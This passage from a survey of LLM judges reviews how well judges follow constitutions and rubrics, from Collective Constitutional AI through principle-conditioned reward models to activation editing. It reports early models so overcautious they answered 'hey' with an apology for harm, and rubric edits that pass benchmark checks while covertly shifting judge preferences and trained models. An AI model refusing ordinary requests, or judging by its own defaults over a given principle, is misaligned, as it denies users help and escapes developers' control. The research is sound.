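Overall agreement with people can also hide changes in individual labels. If new instructions correct 300 labels and spoil 300 others, agreement stays the same. In an example from Clifford and colleagues, two models each derived a constitution from the same human preferences. One constitution stressed understanding the user's concerns and staying in character, and the other stressed inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice. The two constitutions predicted people's choices on new pairs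 with almost equal accuracy, 65.7% and 66.0%. At those accuracies, their predictions could match on nearly every pair or on as few as 32% of them.

Changes in labels can affect the trained model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained two models on different sets of AI labels and found that human evaluators preferred the model whose labels agreed better with people's judgments, but they caution that two models are too few for a firm conclusion.

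### A constitution written by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process and compares a model trained on this constitution with one trained on Anthropic's own.

The 1,002 participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on the online platform Polis. Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers kept those with broad support in both of the opinion groups that Polis identified, merged similar ones, and reworded them as instructions for choosing between responses. About half of the ideas in the resulting Public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, which the study calls the Standard constitution. The Public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities,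 and it more often described what a response should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution. Everything else was the same, including the human data on helpfulness, the harmful prompts, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
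| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores rate models by their results in head-to-head comparisons. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the time, so people barely distinguished the two models on harmlessness and did not distinguish them on helpfulness.

The two models differed on other tests. The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of the BBQ benchmark, with a comparatively large reduction for disability, which fits its constitution's emphasis on accessibility. On questions from opinion surveys, both models leaned towards the same political groups, but the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less like those of every group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with its principles on impartiality.

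The models also answered some questions noticeably differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. But two of the researchers wrote these questions to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

#### Why similar models do not show that the judge ignored the text

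The two models could have scored similarly even if the judge followed the constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, and both models started from the same pretrained model and learned helpfulness from the same human labels. Tests of knowledge and mathematics should also give similar results, because neither constitution was about those subjects.

The choice of training prompts probably hid some of the remaining difference. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* says that using the same prompts for both models was "likely a mistake", because some public principles were barely relevant to them. Suppose the prompt asks how to break into a neighbour's wifi and the principle favours the response that is more accessible to people with disabilities. If both responses are equally accessible, the principle doesn't determine which one to choose, and the judge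 has to rely on its own preferences.

Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for harmful behaviour. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in the final training, which would also have reduced any difference the constitutions made to the models.

The measured differences do not prove that the judge followed the constitution well. Constitutional AI also uses principles when the model criticises and rewrites its own answers, so some of the differences may come from that stage rather than from the judge's labels. With only one model per constitution, the study also cannot show how much two models trained on the same constitution would differ by chance. Using the same random seeds does not rule out such differences, because even a few changed labels can alter the rest of training.

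A direct test would label the same pairs under both constitutions and count how many labels changed. Neither Anthropic's post nor the main text of the paper reports such a count, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of how well the models followed their constitutions. The closest substitute is the PRISM experiment by Findeis and colleagues, in which swapping the constitutions changed at least 23.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

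### Rubric edits that pass the usual checks

Small changes to a rubric can have large effects that ordinary tests miss. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) reports that some edits left a judge's benchmark scores intact but shifted its preferences in a consistent direction on other material. On the target tasks, the judge's accuracy fell by up to 27.9%. The edits could look like natural refinements that kept the original criteria. Models trained on the resulting labels also picked up the shift.

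The 27.9% drop is the largest across several datasets and judges, so other careful rewordings may do less damage. But the drop came from changing the rubric while keeping the same judge, so labels do not depend only on the judge's fixed defaults.

But a rubric's author would not want this kind of influence, because the judges failed on criterion invariance. The new wording might have given the judges a new preference, or let an existing one affect their judgments more.

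The result also makes earlier studies less reassuring than they seemed. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that detailed instructions barely changed average agreement with people, but an average over a broad sample could stay about the same while labels on one subject got much worse. A developer who checks a revised rubric only against a general benchmark could miss that decline.

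## Tests of ways to make judges follow the supplied principle

A developer whose judge departs from its rubric can rewrite the rubric, train the judge to use rubrics, or alter the judge's internal computation. Researchers have tried all three, but most measured how well judges agreed with each other or with people, and rarely gave a judge a principle that conflicts with its default preferences.

### Giving the judge an official answer

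In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin tested how well inexpensive judges grade open-ended answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each of these six configurations completed an answer sheet, and Lin added a sheet of official answers and a blank sheet. Each configuration then graded all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 verdicts.

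The judges always gave the blank sheet zero and gave the official answers 99% of the marks on average. Among the answers written by models, which answer was marked explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and which judge marked it explained 0.2%. Most of the rest came from particular judges marking particular answers more generously. More reasoning effort by a writer raised its marks by up to 14.3 points out of 100, but more effort by a judge changed the marks it gave by at most 0.6 points. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same marks as the cheap judges.

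Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that reflects differences between answers:

answer variance / (answer variance + judge variance + remaining variance)

Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so removing the criteria and score levels made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well cut reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4 points. Without the official answer, judges could still separate good from bad answers to a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores fell to about a third of its previous level.

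Lin concludes that nearly all of the effect of guidance comes from the official answer. That may hold for questions with a right answer, but three of the 12 questions were essays, for which the examiners publish no official answer. The six models' essays scored within 4 points of one another however much guidance the judges had, so the experiment can't show whether criteria matter for essays. Many preference labels also concern responses with no single right answer.

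Lin also never gave the judges official answers that contradicted their own. When Lee and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its accuracy on SciQ fell by about half. Lin's results therefore show that judges agree when they have a good answer key, but don't show that they would follow a key that contradicted their own answers.

The judges showed no sign of preferring longer answers. Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's but averaged almost the same score (0.875 and 0.868). Without human marks, we again can't rule out that the longer answers were slightly worse and gained from their length. The judges also showed no sign of favoring their own model family. Both models' judges scored Sonnet's answers a little higher, and Luna's judges did so by the larger margin.

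### Reward models that take a principle as input

An ordinary reward model does not take the principle as input, so a developer who changes the principle has to collect new labels and retrain the model. Some researchers have instead trained reward models that take the principle as input each time they score a response.

#### RewardAnything

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained such a model from Qwen3-8B as follows:

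1. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set 50 aside for testing.
2. For each pairing of a principle with a user's prompt, several language models wrote responses that tried to follow the principle.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored and ranked the responses. A program built a consensus ranking around the longest ordering that at least three of the four supported.
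4. Qwen3-8B read the principle, the prompt and the responses, and wrote 20 evaluations, each with reasoning, scores and a ranking.
5. Each evaluation earned a reward, mostly for matching the consensus and partly for correct formatting. Confusing two responses of very different quality cost more than confusing two similar ones.
6. Reinforcement learning made the evaluations with above-average rewards more likely.

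The test set, RABench, combines the 50 reserved principles with new prompts. The same four models produced the labels, but two people then checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
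| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
| Three ordinary reward models | 63.0% to 71.4% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |

Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B, but RABench's labels favour several of the models in the table. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini were among the four judges that helped write the labels, and RewardAnything learned from the same four. If those judges share a default preference, RABench counts it as correct unless a human checker objected.

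A model that never saw a principle still got 67.4% of the pairs right (last row), which suggests that general quality decides many of them. This is unsurprising, because the responses came from ten models of very different ability. Adding principles raised accuracy by 14.5 points, or 44% of the 32.6 points that remained.

A few of the principles oppose common defaults. One requires gentle teasing, and a published example applies it to a question about stealing a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave a plain refusal 1 out of 5 because it lacked humour, and gave two joking replies that discouraged theft 5 and 4. A playful reply that began listing tools for the theft got 2, yet RewardAnything ranked it below the refusal. RewardAnything's standing instructions also prohibit endorsing harmful content, which may explain why the ranking contradicts the scores.

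There is better evidence from RM-Bench, whose hard pairs set a short correct answer against a longer, more polished wrong one. Yu and colleagues gave every model a principle that put correctness above length and presentation. RewardAnything chose correctly in 84.4% of the hard pairs, compared with 74.4% for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 35% to 56% for six ordinary reward models. (A later recalculation by other researchers puts RewardAnything at 81.5%.)

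Yu and colleagues also varied the principle while keeping the responses the same. RewardAnything was 82.5% accurate when the principle mentioned only correctness and notably less accurate when correctness and length counted equally, so the text did affect its verdicts. Asking for "accurate and detailed" responses could produce worse results than asking for good ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stated priority between the two goals. But in these pairs the detailed answer is the wrong one, so a judge that followed the request for detail would also do worse.

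#### RLBFF

RewardAnything learned from the verdicts of other judges. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their principles from comments that people had written about responses:

1. They started with 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three written comments per response.
2. DeepSeek-V3 turned each comment into short principles and recorded whether the response satisfied them, quoting the passage that supported each verdict. One such entry reads "includes inline comments: no".
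3. They discarded partial verdicts, unsupported ones, and any principle without a close match in the other annotators' comments. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning.
4. Llama-3.3-70B learned to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response satisfies a principle.
5. The score for a response is ln P(Yes) − ln P(No). A probability of 0.5 for "Yes" gives a score of 0, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2.

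This model scores each response separately, so it can't favour one for coming first, as RewardAnything can. When Wang and colleagues tested RewardAnything on JudgeBench, it chose the correct answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

The RLBFF paper's own test, PrincipleBench, uses unreleased human annotations about seven possible faults. It includes only verdicts on which all three annotators agreed, and only pairs in which one response satisfied the principle and the other did not, which left 487 pairs. The RLBFF model chose correctly in 91.6% of them, a version that reasons before answering in 83.8%, and RewardAnything in 73.5%, though RewardAnything had to choose correctly with the two responses shown in either order.

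However, an ordinary reward model trained on the same prompts and responses scored 89.5% without using the principle. The difference is about ten pairs, which could be chance. The seven principles are clarity, accuracy, relevance, lack of repetition, use of the right language, essential information and meeting the prompt's requirements. None opposes a common default preference, except perhaps lack of repetition, which counts against padding. PrincipleBench therefore provides little evidence about whether a model follows a principle it would not have applied anyway.

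One result in the paper gives reason to doubt that the RLBFF model follows the supplied principle. For JudgeBench's reasoning problems, where one answer is objectively right, Wang and colleagues list "ethical compliance" as the principle. The model was right 74.5% of the time under that principle, but only 69.4% under "accuracy of information". Taken literally, "ethical compliance" should have given the model almost no basis for choosing between the answers, so it may have been answering "Yes" to whichever response seemed better overall.

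Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models do worse on PrincipleBench because they focus on correctness even when the principle is about clarity or repetition. That would mean the models are following their own default preferences, but the researchers did not test this explanation. Neither benchmark reverses a principle while keeping the responses the same.

### Definitions that settle the edge cases

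Judges can also depart from a text because it doesn't cover the case they are judging. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with long documents, one per category. The harassment document has more than 300 lines of required elements, decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. Models from different companies apply a draft of a document to real conversations. Where they disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to an unclear passage and proposes a correction, which a person accepts or rejects.

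The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether somebody intended harassment or hate speech. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT.

| Model | Harassment, paragraph | Harassment, full document | Hate speech, paragraph | Hate speech, full document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
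| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-safeguard-20B | 15.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The largest improvement is 57-fold, for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because judges that nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Harmful conversations are rare, and the full documents exclude many borderline ones. In some comparisons, only 16 conversations counted as harassment.

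Berlin and Swanda measured consistency, but some of their results bear on obedience. When given paragraph-length definitions, models flagged fiction with no real target and hostility directed at an AI. When given the full documents, which exclude such content, the stronger models mostly stopped flagging it. They gave up a cautious default when the text clearly covered the case. Alloula and colleagues found much more resistance to safety policies that contradicted the judge's defaults, but those policies classified all self-harm content as safe, while many moderators would accept the exclusions in Berlin and Swanda's documents.

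GPT-5.4 Nano did less well. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not. Nano reacted to harmful keywords and missed the exclusions that followed, which could come from a cautious default or from trouble with long instructions. Even the strongest models disagreed on 191 verdicts. In most of the disagreements that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, the models cited different provisions of the same document, and the choice between those provisions depended on how suspicious to be of the user.

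Given the same text, three human annotators disagreed about non-violent crime in 30.1% of 392 conversations from another dataset, compared with 8.4% for three leading models. The annotators often put a conversation in a neighbouring category or flagged alarming language without working through the rules.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fixes the interpretation of each criterion in advance, requires the judge to cite evidence from the text, and aligns the judge's scores with the way people use the scale. On four benchmarks, this brought scores closer to human ones in most settings and made them more stable when the wording or order of the criteria changed.

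Clear criteria can still interfere with one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes judges whose verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt, even though the response stays the same. The paper proposes a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, to reduce this interference. Grading one criterion per prompt would also avoid the problem, but it would require more calls to the judge.

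### Editing a judge's internal activations

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, that later layers use. Researchers can estimate how these numbers change when, for example, a response gets longer. They can then remove that change while the judge is running and see whether its verdict is different.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited the internal workings of 41 judges. Switching off the attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) most responsible for position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing the direction associated with length lowered the paper's measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 but left the judges' agreement with human labels unchanged.

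The judges' activations still often contained the information needed for a better verdict. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer has superficial appeal, 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Much of that accuracy came from length, since always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% there. After they removed the influence of length and other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels.

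A classifier that reads the judge's activations recovers human preferences, but it does not make the judge attend to a principle. It learns from labelled examples which response people chose, so a new principle would need new labels. On two datasets where judges scored single answers against a rubric, the classifier did no better than the judge's own score.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tried telling judges to ignore length and position, as Soumik had suggested for formatting. Average accuracy across six judges and four benchmarks was 56.8% with the ordinary prompt and 61.7% with this instruction. Averaging the verdicts from both answer orders gave 60.0%, and the classifier reached 68.2% with 256 labels. In a separate comparison, a light form of fine-tuning beat the classifier, 72.4% to 63.4%, so editing or reading activations is not always the best use of labelled data.

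Other biases have their own directions in a judge's activations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied seven surface cues, including extra words and invented reviewer opinions. A note that most reviewers found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 1.6 points out of 10, while a few extra explanatory phrases raised it by less than 0.2. For three of the cues, adding the matching direction to the activations for a clean answer produced a biased score, and subtracting it for a biased answer roughly restored the original score. Random changes of the same size had far less effect. Xu and colleagues present this as a test of what causes the bias, not as a practical way to remove it.

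Restoring a judge's attention to a criterion would require a direction in its activations for the criterion itself. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for one in 25 small models that score English essays. They had another model spoil one quality of a good essay, such as its grammar, and two trained raters checked the result. They then took the average difference in activations between the good and spoiled versions as the direction for that criterion.

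In the two longer writing tasks, the models represented criteria such as grammar and relevance along partly separate directions. But pushing along the grammar direction raised the score of an essay with bad grammar by only about 2% more than pushing along another criterion's direction. Ten comparisons could be tested reliably, and none showed a detectable advantage for the matching direction. The directions seemed to affect scores mainly through a shared representation of overall quality, perhaps because human raters also let their general impression affect each score.

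The experiments used base models with at most 10 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions, and each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of essays. A modern judge may connect its criteria to its scores more selectively. So far, the experiments show how to weaken particular biases by intervening inside the model, but not how to make a judge base its verdict on the criterion it was given.

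### Matching the remedy to the failure

The remedies address different failures, and few of the tests used a principle that conflicted with the judge's default preferences. The table also includes remedies from earlier sections, such as the attribute weights that Cao and colleagues learned from preference labels.

| Failure | Remedy | Did the test oppose a default? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't tell which answer is right | Official answer in the prompt | No |
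| The judge overrules a reference it believes is false | Stricter prompt, reasoning mode | Yes |
| The text leaves edge cases open | Detailed definitions | Partly, through exclusions for content that models tended to flag |
| The rubric sets no priorities | Learned weights, or a stated trade-off rule with reasoning mode | Only the rule, which banned counting criteria |
| The reward model never sees the principle | Principle as an input | On RM-Bench's hard pairs and some of RABench, but hardly on PrincipleBench |
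| The judge favours its own responses | Panel of judges from different families | Yes, on code that failed its tests |
| The judge favours a position or length | Both orders, edited activations | Yes, on LLMBar, but with no change of principle |

A developer needs to know why a judge is failing before choosing a fix, since a longer definition won't help a judge that picks whichever response comes first. Fixing one bias can also expose another. On LLMBar, averaging the verdicts from both orders lowered the judges' accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had masked part of their preference for longer answers.
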